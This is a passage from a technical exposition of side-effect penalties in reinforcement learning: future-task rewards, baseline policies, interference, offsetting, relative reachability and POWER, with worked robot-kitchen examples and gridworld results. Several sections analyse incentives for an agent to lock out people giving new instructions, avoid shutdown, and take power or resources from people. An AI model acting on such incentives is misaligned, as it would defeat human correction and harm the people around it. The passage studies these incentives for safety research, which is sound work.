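This turns the original game, a *partially observable* MDP in which the agent cannot see something that matters, into an ordinary MDP. Solving partially observable MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and so computationally intractable in general, whereas efficient methods exist for ordinary MDPs. A constant $p$ is a reasonable choice for a designer who knows only the average waiting time, because it assumes the least beyond that average. If she expects to give the true goal after ten steps on average, she sets $p = 0.1$.

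For the robot cook, the raw egg is worth $p\gamma / \left(1 - (1-p)\gamma\right)$ by this formula. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an order that takes five steps on average to arrive ($p = 0.2$), that is about 0.643, so the robot should wait. If the order takes ten steps on average ($p = 0.1$), the raw egg is worth about 0.474, and the robot should cook it now. Waiting and cooking now are equally good at $p = 1/9$, an average wait of nine steps.

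### How close the 2020 proposal comes

Dividing $R'$ by $1-p$ does not change which policy is best, so we can set it directly beside the reward that the 2020 agent receives in a non-terminal state:

- the game: $\bar R(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}\, \bar V(s)$
- the 2020 proposal: $r(s) + \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i) V_i^*(s)$

Turner and colleagues describe the proposal by Krakovna and colleagues as approximately a special case of their own theorem, in which $\mathcal{D}$ gives equal probability to every reward function that rewards a single state. The two are close but differ in several ways.

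One difference is the reward for the current task. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over single-state rewards, $\bar R(s)$ is the same in every state. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should then only preserve its ability to achieve goals until its goal is revealed. The 2020 agent has a known task with its own reward $r$. The proof still works if we replace $\bar R$ with $r$, because it never uses the assumption that $\bar R$ and $\bar V$ come from the same distribution. But this changes the game to one in which the agent works on a known task until someone interrupts it with another.

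The timing also differs. The agent in the game cannot affect when the goal is revealed, but in the 2020 proposal the future task begins as soon as the agent finishes the current one. This is why $D(s)$ rises to 1 in a terminal state.

The game also handles discounting differently from Krakovna and colleagues. They use one factor $\gamma$ for the chance that the current task continues, for planning during that task and for the distance to future goals. The game keeps the chance of continuing, $1-p$, separate from the discount on later rewards, and the agent plans with their product until the new goal is revealed. If both are 0.9, it plans with 0.81 before the revelation and 0.9 afterwards. These two planning factors could be equal only if $p$ were 0, and then no new goal would ever arrive.

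The comparison suggests a less arbitrary way to choose $\beta$ than trial and error. In the game, the weight on later ability follows from how soon the designer expects to give the true goal. With $p = 0.1$, the weight is $1/9$, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.11$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. This only helps a designer who can measure current and future tasks on the same scale, and she still has to supply $\mathcal{D}$, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify in practice.

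### What happens when a premise fails

If nobody ever reveals the goal, the robot wastes time by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that no further information can resolve. In the game, as the expected wait grows without limit, the agent does best by maximising the average reward $\bar R$. It may then prefer a compromise. If every customer would accept a poached egg and the robot received a reward of 0.6 for it, the robot should poach the egg now instead of guessing between fried and boiled.

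A goal can also arrive too late. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay sometimes means missing a window of opportunity. If the gas runs out after three steps, an order that arrives at step four is useless. A constant discount factor does not capture such a deadline, so the model of the environment has to include it.

If the robot already knows the order, it should cook immediately and earn 1 instead of $\gamma$. When a known goal is further in the future, the robot has a reason to protect whatever that goal requires, but this is ordinary planning. A robot that knows it must boil an egg tomorrow needs a pot and gains nothing from keeping the frying pan intact.

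Options also stop mattering if the agent can quickly undo anything it does. Turner and colleagues prove that when every state leaves the agent equally able to pursue later goals, it should simply maximise the average reward. An agent that can always return to where it was within a few steps comes close to this case if $\gamma$ is near 1.

The case for waiting can weaken, or even reverse, when the agent's own actions affect what it learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "dependent learning". An oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, and the value of that information favours some development. They argue that such cases are less common in conservation, since a biologist can study a plant without clearing its habitat. Such cases may be more common for an agent that learns about people's goals by acting. If the robot could find out how a customer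 likes eggs only by serving one, it would have a reason to cook the first egg straight away.

The agent might also try to prevent the revelation. In the original game, it gains nothing by doing so, because the human reveals the reward that already counts and the agent could always carry on as before. It can gain in the version where a new task replaces the old one. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on its current task and would earn a total of 5 on the next task, on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working on the current task forever is worth 10, while an interruption after one step leaves the robot with $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. The robot would therefore earn more by locking out the person with the new instructions, if it can. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the time of revelation is independent of the agent's actions. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent in a shared environment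 may prevent people from correcting it, or may go too far away for them to reach it easily.

The last premise is that the agent will make the best possible use of every option it has kept once the goal is revealed, which the formulas assume by using the optimal value $V^*$. If the robot instead mishears orders and cooks the right dish only with probability $q$, waiting one step is worth $0.9q$, which beats guessing only if $q$ is above about 0.56. An agent that rewards itself for keeping options it cannot use well will give up too much reward to keep them.

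Options can lose their value if whoever uses them has other aims, even if that person is competent. Suppose a second cook takes over after one step and always boils the egg. Leaving the egg raw is then worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the first cook should fry or boil it himself. If the second cook deliberately serves the wrong dish, leaving it raw is worth nothing. Kreps's preference for flexibility excludes such cases because it requires that a longer menu is never worse. In the model by Dekel and colleagues, a person can sometimes prefer commitment, like a dieter who avoids restaurants that serve cake.

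The later goal may also be worse than the earlier one. In the game, the revealed reward function is the true one, so later instructions are always better informed than earlier ones. Witsenhausen examined a similar assumption, which he called the "hindsight criterion", under which a plan is judged by the preferences people will hold at the end. He thought this made sense only if experience made people wiser, and he doubted that historians would accept more than a slight trend toward wisdom beneath vast fluctuations. The future-task reward distinguishes wise from unwise instructions only through $F$. If the designer gives a harmful task some probability, the agent earns reward for remaining able to carry it out.

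## Interference and the default course of action

People other than the agent also make future tasks impossible, often with good reason. The future-task reward falls by the same amount whether a customer eats a piece of sushi or the agent throws it away, because either act makes every future task involving that piece impossible. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has a reason to take food from a person who is about to eat.

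### Taking a customer's meal

Suppose a robot works in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries one dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it at step 3. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen door. The direct route takes four steps. A longer route takes six and lets the robot lift the dish off the belt on the way. The rest is as in the vase example: ten goals are equally likely, five of them need the uneaten sushi, every goal still within reach is two steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

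On the direct route the sushi is uneaten at steps 0, 1 and 2, which have a combined weight of 0.271. The robot's average ability is 0.81 until then and 0.405 afterwards, so the auxiliary total is $\beta(0.271 \times 0.81 + 0.729 \times 0.405) \approx 0.515\beta$. On the longer route the ability stays at 0.81. The totals are:

- direct route: $0.656 + 0.515\beta$
- longer route, taking the sushi: $0.531 + 0.81\beta$

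The robot takes the sushi when $\beta$ is above about 0.42. A weight of 0.5, which was enough to send the robot around the vase in the vase example, therefore also sends it out of its way to take the customer's sushi. A $\beta$ between the two thresholds, 0.38 and 0.42, would make the robot spare the vase and leave the sushi, but the thresholds would be identical if the customer ate one step earlier. No choice of $\beta$ can separate the two cases reliably, because $\beta$ scales the reward for sparing the vase and the reward for taking the sushi by the same factor.

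### Defining the incentive

Krakovna and colleagues explain what is wrong with the second robot by introducing a *baseline policy* $\pi'$, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. They assume that the agent should depart from the default only to complete its current task. Departing from it for any other purpose is *interference*.

The definition isolates those other purposes by removing the current task. Set its reward to 0 in every state, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. The *no-reward value* of a policy $\pi$ is then:

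$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, where $\pi'$ is the default policy. An agent with no task could then get more reward by departing from the default.

The robot in the restaurant has this incentive at every positive $\beta$, since standing still is worth $0.515\beta$ and taking the sushi is worth $0.81\beta$. When $\beta$ is below 0.42, it leaves the sushi alone only because the detour takes too long. If the belt ran beside the direct route, the robot would take the sushi at any positive $\beta$.

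Krakovna and colleagues use an environment with two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, to show how common the incentive is. We can think of $x_0$ as "the sushi is uneaten" and $x_1$ as "the customer has eaten it". Action $a$ leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$, action $b$ keeps the agent in $x_0$, and no action leads back from $x_1$. The baseline policy always takes action $a$, so by default the customer eats the sushi.

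There are two possible future tasks, "reach $x_0$" with probability $F(0)$ and "reach $x_1$" with probability $F(1)$. From $x_0$ they are worth 1 and $\gamma$, because the agent is already in $x_0$ and can get to $x_1$ in one step. From $x_1$ they are worth 0 and 1. Both policies start in $x_0$ and collect the same reward there. The weights on all the later steps add up to $\gamma$, so:

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1)$$

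$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\left[F(0) + \gamma F(1)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{int}}$ always takes action $b$. Its value is higher whenever $F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1)$, which simplifies to:

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$$

If the two tasks are equally likely and $\gamma = 0.9$, the default is worth $0.545\beta$ and blocking it is worth $0.95\beta$. The incentive disappears only if $F(0)$ is at most $1/11$, or about 0.09. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about 0.01. An agent that postpones the irreversible event keeps everything the event would destroy and only delays what the event would make possible. The delay matters little to a patient agent, so it has an incentive to prevent almost any irreversible event that it can prevent with little loss of reward.

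### Adding a reference agent

The repair is to compare the agent with a hypothetical *reference agent* that follows the baseline policy. The calculation at step $T$ becomes:

1. The reference agent follows $\pi'$ from the initial state $s_0$ for $T$ steps and arrives in state $s'_T$. The real agent is in state $s_T$.
2. The agent draws a future task $i$, with goal state $g_i$, from $F$.
3. Both agents pursue $g_i$ as well as possible, each from its own state. If one arrives first, it waits there for the other.
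4. The task pays 1, discounted by the time taken, once both have arrived.

Because the reference agent starts from $s_0$, this comparison is called the *initial baseline*. Let $n$ be the number of steps that the real agent needs to reach the goal, and $n'$ the number that the reference agent needs. The value of a future task now depends on both:

$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}\right]$$

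The formula uses the larger number of steps because the reward comes only when the slower agent arrives. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the formula satisfies the Bellman equation for this two-agent task. The core of the proof is that each step brings the slower agent one step closer and adds one factor of $\gamma$, while an agent that has already arrived stays at distance 0.

In a deterministic environment, $n$ and $n'$ are fixed numbers, so the average is not needed. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller value:

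$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives the following values.

| Steps for the agent | Steps for the reference agent | Value of the task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.81 | the agent keeps the full reward |
| 5 | 2 | 0.590 | the agent loses reward for being farther away |
| 2 | 5 | 0.590 | the agent gains nothing by being closer |
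| 2 | never arrives | 0 | the agent gains nothing by preserving the option |
| never arrives | 2 | 0 | the agent loses everything the task could pay |

In the restaurant, the reference agent stands still and the customer eats the sushi at step 3. After that, the five goals that need the sushi give no reward, whether or not the robot has the dish. Both routes therefore give the same auxiliary total of $0.515\beta$, so the robot takes the direct route at every weight. The vase is still protected, because a reference agent that stands still leaves it whole. A robot that breaks it loses exactly as much as before, and the threshold remains at 0.38.

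### The link to relative reachability

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had reached nearly the same result from a different starting point. Their 2018 penalty, *relative reachability*, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each state, compared with a baseline state. Write $R(s; g)$ for the reachability of $g$ from $s$, which is $\gamma^n$ if the journey takes $n$ steps. The penalty is then:

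$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{g} \max\left(R(s'; g) - R(s; g),\, 0\right)$$

For any two numbers, $\min(x, y) = y - \max(y - x, 0)$. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, we can apply this to each goal and take the average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_g \min\left(R(s;g),\, R(s';g)\right) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_g R(s';g) \;-\; d_{RR}(s; s')$$

The left side is the future-task reward with a baseline, apart from the factors $\beta$ and $D$. The first term on the right is the ability of the reference agent, which the real agent cannot change. So at any time step, the agent maximizes the future-task reward by minimizing the relative reachability penalty.

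The 2018 version applied the penalty at full weight on every step, which gave the agent an extra reason to finish quickly. It also did not explain why reachability should matter. The 2020 derivation explains that if a state is harder to reach, the agent would do less well on a future task of reaching it.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such methods, write the value of a task in a way that shows how the comparison weights different losses:

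$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \gamma^{n'} \times \gamma^{\max(n - n',\, 0)}$$

The first factor is what the task would be worth by default, and the second is the fraction of that value that the agent has kept. If the agent puts a goal three steps farther away, it always keeps about 73 per cent of the value at $\gamma = 0.9$, but the loss is 0.22 for a goal two steps from the default state and 0.094 for a goal ten steps away.

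### Why interference no longer pays

The proof for deterministic environments is short. At step $T$, the larger of $n$ and $n'$ is at least $n'$, so no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ from a future task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent. It has $n = n'$ and earns exactly $\gamma^{n'}$ from every task. The baseline policy thus earns the maximum at every step, and its total is also the maximum:

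$$W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

By the definition above, there is no interference incentive.

The proof gives each step the weight $1-\gamma$, so it covers agents whose task never ends. An agent that can end its task can also choose when the comparison happens. Suppose the kitchen door is two steps away. If the robot goes through it at step 2, the task ends while the sushi is still on the belt in both worlds, and the auxiliary total is $0.81\beta$, compared with $0.515\beta$ for standing still. Even without a task reward, the robot would therefore leave before the customer could eat. This is an interference incentive under the formal definition, though a much milder one, because the robot has no reason to touch the dish.

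### A clumsy visitor

Chance events cause a more serious problem, because the agent and the reference agent may end up in different states even when both follow the baseline policy. The proof only works if they end up in the same state.

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's default is to stay in one place in a room. A visitor walks in and, 10 per cent of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and should not itself break the vase in the other 90 per cent.

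Take the future task "put flowers in the vase", which is two steps away if the vase is whole. The formula for $V_i^*(s_T, s'_T)$ treats the two agents' luck as independent, as though each had its own visitor. Once the visitors have left, the expected value of the task is:

- if the agent does nothing: $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.656$, because both vases must have survived
- if the agent keeps the visitor out: $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, because only the reference agent's vase was at risk

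The agent earns more by barring the door, so the interference incentive is back.

It disappears again if both agents meet the same visitor on the same day. Then both vases survive or neither does, and doing nothing is also worth 0.729. An agent that breaks the vase itself still earns 0. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest that the baseline policy should be optimal for each fixed *random seed*, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where nobody can replay the same chance events.

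In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formalize such a comparison. They use a structural causal model, which represents all chance as separate noise variables and computes every other variable from its causes and its own noise. They work out what would have happened under a default action by changing the action and keeping the noise the same.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, so they cannot be distinguished by outcome statistics. But the first never kills a patient who would have lived without it, while the second does so in 10 per cent of cases, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered untreated. Likewise, a robot that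 breaks the vase on one day in ten, but never on the visitor's clumsy days, causes as many breakages as the visitor does, and we can see that it caused any harm only by comparing outcomes day by day.

The method needs the causal model, and data on outcomes are not enough to determine it. After seeing the visitor stumble, the robot would have to know whether he would also have stumbled if the robot had been somewhere else. For most of their results, Richens and colleagues assume the model is known, but they also describe how to calculate upper bounds on the harm when it is not.

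Even a perfect model may not be enough in a world that is very sensitive to small changes. If the robot makes the visitor pause for a second at the door, he may stumble when he otherwise would not have. Lindner and colleagues warn that, in such a world, almost any ordinary action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. A large weight on the comparison makes the agent do nothing, while a weight small enough to let it act may also let it cause real damage, because the comparison does not distinguish damage from harmless changes such as slightly different weather.

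### Choosing the default

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked how to choose a baseline policy, since doing nothing seemed bad for an autonomous car that would then never get anywhere. In a reply published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the authors said that the default course of action represents only what would happen anyway, which for the car means sitting in the garage. It is neither a safe course of action nor a good way to reach a goal. They granted that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, as when the agent stands by while a human driver causes a collision. But that collision is not a side effect of the agent's actions, because the agent does not cause it.

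The answer works for the car in the garage because the reference agent leaves the car parked and undamaged, so the real agent loses reward if it dents the car on the way to the shops. The task reward gives the real agent a reason to leave the garage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that work on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance.

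The answer is much weaker for a car that is already moving. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is at speed, so a reference agent that does nothing soon crashes. After the crash, the reference agent can no longer complete any future task that needs a working car. The real agent then gets no auxiliary reward for those tasks whatever it does, so the auxiliary reward gives it no reason to avoid a crash of its own. The same problem applies to smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if doing nothing always leads to a crash on a winding road, an agent will incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The default need not be safe for the purpose of assigning blame, but the reward only protects things that the default would leave intact.

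The obvious remedy is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues considered this in 2018 but thought such a default hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, though this takes time and is not always feasible. In medicine, Richens and colleagues would compare a drug with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 blog post in which Kosoy proposed an agent that always delegates to a human as a standard of performance. Such an agent might also serve as a default for the moving car, since a human driver would probably keep the car and the coffee intact.

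*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that some environments lack a "no-op", an action that has no effect, so an agent in them has no obvious way to do nothing. One could define inaction as the agent being switched off, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that this is not straightforward to express as a policy. Their 2020 method takes the baseline policy as given, and they leave the choice of policy to later work.

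### Undoing completed work

The initial baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. In the default world the vase breaks, so the real agent stands beside a whole vase while the reference agent has only the pieces.

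The agent earns no auxiliary reward for having saved the vase, because the reference agent cannot reach any goal that needs the vase intact. But goals that involve a *broken* vase are now farther away for the real agent than for the reference agent. Suppose five of ten equally likely goals involve a broken vase, and each is two steps away for the reference agent and five for the real one. The real agent's average ability is then lower by $0.5 \times (0.81 - 0.590) \approx 0.11$. It can recover this loss by collecting the reward for saving the vase and then putting the vase back on the belt. In 2018 tests, relative reachability with an initial baseline produced this behaviour, which is called *offsetting*. Without discounting, so that only impossible goals counted as a loss, the version that penalised only decreases in reachability avoided it.

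Some offsetting is useful. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The vase would have survived by default, so an agent with an initial baseline has a reason to close the door behind it. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes both useful and harmful offsetting.

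Krakovna and colleagues prefer to keep the initial baseline and let the task reward prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns 1 in every state where the vase is off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept side effects to collect it. Many tasks have no distinct finished state. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

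### The gridworld tests of 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested their proposal in small grids where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. There were four kinds of environment:

- *Sushi* had a conveyor belt that moved one square after every action of the agent. A person ate the dish if it reached the end. The shortest path to the goal left the dish alone, and a longer one removed it from the belt.
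- *Vase* had a vase on the shortest path to the goal.
- *Box* was the environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which the agent should push a box to the right and not into a corner.
- *Soko-coin* was based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent had to collect two or three coins among as many boxes, and it could get to them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it could not retrieve them. Each coin disappeared when the agent collected it, so the task itself was irreversible.

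In the 2018 version of the Sushi test, both routes to the goal were equally long, and an agent without any penalty avoided the dish most of the time, but not always. Once the route past the dish was longer, an agent's only reason to take that route was the auxiliary reward.

All agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They received either no auxiliary reward, the reversibility reward, or the future-task reward with or without a baseline. To calculate the future-task reward, the agents sampled ten possible tasks. They learned the effects of the baseline policy from their own experience of staying put, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet stayed put. An exact model of the baseline gave similar results.

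Krakovna and colleagues gave each agent the largest $\beta$ at which it still earned the full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it if the agent used a neural network. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
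|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agents behaved as the theory predicts. The agent without a baseline took the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. The reversibility agent also left the sushi alone, but only because the moving belt made the initial state unreachable whatever the agent did, so its auxiliary reward was always 0. In Soko-coin, it lost its auxiliary reward as soon as it collected a coin, and then pushed boxes against the walls as freely as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

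The exact agents had converged to the optimal policy for their reward, so their results show what behavior the reward itself encourages. The network agents' results show how much of that behavior remains under approximation. On Sushi, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In the largest environment, the network agents still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without an auxiliary reward. In the four environments where nothing moved on its own, the reported figures are the same with and without a baseline.

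Reviewers of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues were initially concerned that its grids and rewards were simple and its worlds deterministic, but they agreed to accept it after the reply. One reviewer regarded the conceptual analysis as the main contribution. That seems right, since grids of this size can show that an incentive exists but not how strongly it would affect an agent in a larger world.

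### Does the agent need an optimal policy for every task?

The formula uses the optimal value of every future task, for the real agent and for the reference agent. A reviewer considered this highly restrictive. In a reply that NeurIPS also published, the authors said that the agent never has to carry out the optimal policies, because it needs only their values, which a neural network can estimate.

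The network is a *universal value function approximator* (UVFA). An ordinary value function takes a state and estimates how much reward the agent can expect from there. A UVFA takes a state *and* a goal, so a single network can estimate the value of any goal from any state, including pairs it wasn't trained on. The 2020 version had two small parts, which turned the starting state and the goal into five numbers each. The network then multiplied the corresponding numbers, added the products and converted the sum into a value between 0 and 1.

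After each move, the agent updated its estimates for ten goals it was not pursuing, drawn from a stored set of 100 states it had encountered. In a deterministic world, the agent can then query the network twice for each future task, once from its own state and once from the reference agent's, and count the smaller value.

Estimating distances with a network reduces the computation the method needs. In the Soko-coin environment with three boxes, only the network version was feasible, because the exact version ran out of memory. But the network can estimate distances well only if they resemble something the agent has experienced. Training may also be unstable, because the auxiliary reward changes while the agent is still learning it. Krakovna and colleagues thought this might explain some of the variation in their results, but the variation did not decrease when they froze the auxiliary reward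 after an initial period of exploration.

### Larger and later tests

In a larger experiment from the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied a related penalty, attainable utility preservation, to four tasks from SafeLife, a much more complex and chaotic test suite. This method penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other rewards. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly examined the problem at evaluation time, for example by letting an agent use simulated tools and watching for risky actions. Such tests can reveal side effects but do not reward the agent for avoiding them.

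A later gridworld experiment is directly relevant to the claim that a default need not be safe. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based an environment on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns a reward for reaching a goal as quickly as possible, and in some versions a vat stands in the way. They also penalized side effects, which they measured by comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing.

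With the penalty, an empty vat survived in 99.5 per cent of the final training episodes, compared with 3.8 per cent without it. In another version, a person was trapped inside the vat. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat because it was in the way, which freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes. With the penalty, it freed the person in 0.3 per cent. The person stays in the vat by default, so the penalty treats breaking the vat as a side effect but not leaving the person inside. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent by adding a separate reward based on the agent's estimate of the trapped person's situation.

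## Keeping options open and seeking power

A robot that takes a customer's sushi keeps an option it would otherwise have lost. Under the basic future-task reward, which has no baseline, the robot would earn just as much for gaining an option it never had, such as access to a locked pantry. Having many options is one ordinary meaning of power, and the basic reward is almost identical to a formal measure of an agent's power.

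### POWER as average ability

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function $R$ and draw it from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Their measure, POWER, adjusts the average optimal value over these goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

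Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front makes the weights on later steps add up to 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step onwards if it learns its goal now and pursues it as well as possible.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small network of states, where each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. We can picture three of those states as places a robot might end up.

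- In a *locked cupboard*, the robot has to take whatever reward the cupboard gives. That is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2.
- In one of *two connected rooms*, the robot can stay where it is or move to the other room and stay there. Once it knows the rewards, it picks the better room. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3.
- In a *room with a steep ramp*, the robot can drive to the top but rolls back down one step later. If the top gives the higher reward, the robot can collect it only on every other step. Its POWER is $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$, or about 0.588 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

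To compare POWER with the future-task reward, suppose that each goal is a single state, which pays 1 for every step the agent spends there, and that all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent reaches the goal in $N$ steps and can stay, it collects $\gamma^N + \gamma^{N+1} + \ldots = \gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ leaves $\gamma^N$, the value that the future-task reward gives to the same goal. With $A(s)$ for the agent's average ability, as before:

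$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[A(s) - \frac{1-\gamma}{|\mathcal{S}|}\right]$$

Here, only $A(s)$ can differ between states, so the two measures rank the states in the same order. This holds exactly in the toy room with the vase, because the robot can always stay where it is.

Average ability and POWER differ when the agent cannot stay at a goal. A future task ends when the agent reaches its goal, so for average ability a state that lasts one step counts as much as one that lasts forever. In both the room with the ramp and the two connected rooms, the robot can reach its present state in zero steps and one other state in one step. Its average ability is therefore $(1+\gamma)/|\mathcal{S}|$ in both, but its POWER is higher in the two connected rooms. Which measure is better depends on the task, because a photographer needs a scene to last only a moment, while someone who asks for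 a tidy kitchen expects it to stay tidy.

Apart from this difference, the basic future-task agent maximises its task reward plus a multiple of its expected POWER when the task ends. It therefore has an incentive to gain power even when power doesn't help with its current task.

### Preserving, acquiring and taking options

The basic reward depends on how many goals the agent can reach and how quickly, not on how it became able to reach them, so it doesn't distinguish three cases that people would want to tell apart. An agent *preserves* an option when it keeps open a goal that would have stayed open if it had done nothing. It *acquires* an option when it opens a goal that would otherwise have been out of reach, without depriving anyone else. It *takes* an option when it opens such a goal by depriving someone else, as the robot does with the sushi.

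Suppose a robot in a restaurant kitchen has ten equally likely goals, each either two steps away or unreachable, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each reachable goal then adds 0.081 to the robot's average ability. If the robot does nothing, it can reach six goals, two of which need a vase. Of the other four, two need a pantry that nobody uses, and a spare key to it hangs on a hook. The other two need a knife, and the cook is using the only one. No goal specifies who holds the key or the knife.

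| What the robot does | Goals it can reach | Ability under the basic reward | Ability with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| breaks the vase | 4 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| takes the spare key | 8 | 0.648 | 0.486 |
| takes the cook's knife | 8 | 0.648 | 0.486 |
| breaks the vase and takes the spare key | 6 | 0.486 | 0.324 |

The basic reward encourages all three kinds of behaviour. It gives the robot as much reason to pick up the key or take the knife as to spare the vase. The cook's loss affects the reward only if it leaves the robot itself unable to reach some state of the kitchen.

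The robot may even have a special reason to take things from people, because people can refuse it. Suppose the cook kept the pantry key and unlocked the door only half the times the robot needed it. A goal behind the door would then be worth 0.405, compared with 0.81 if the robot had the key itself.

The last row of the table shows another fault of the basic reward, which is that a gain can cancel out damage. The robot breaks the vase, picks up a key and ends with the same average ability as if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in *empowerment*, an older measure of control defined as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. If an agent broke a vase by putting it on the belt in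 place of the sushi, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for lost empowerment could miss the damage. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of the number of steps. In one of their examples, it has one value when that number is odd and another when it is even, so it doesn't converge as the number grows.

The baseline version avoids the cancellation because it compares the robot with the reference agent separately for each goal. A key that opens the pantry adds no reward, because the reference agent cannot get in, and the robot still loses the two goals that need the vase. The baseline version therefore rewards the robot only for preserving options.

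However, it does not penalise the robot for acquiring or taking them. Suppose the robot earns 1 for preparing a dish. This takes four steps with the cook's knife, or six if the robot waits for its turn. The auxiliary total is $0.486\beta$ either way, so the totals are:

- takes the knife: $0.656 + 0.486\beta$
- waits: $0.531 + 0.486\beta$

The robot takes the knife at every $\beta$, as it would with no auxiliary reward. If some goals did require the cook to have the knife, the robot would lose only a little reward, since it could hand the knife back in a step or two.

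Krakovna and colleagues would not count this as interference, because the robot departs from the default to complete its task. They leave other undesirable incentives to later work. Attainable utility preservation tries to remove the incentive to gain power by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. How much this penalty matters depends on how often ordinary tasks give an agent a reason to gain power.

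### What "most reward functions" means

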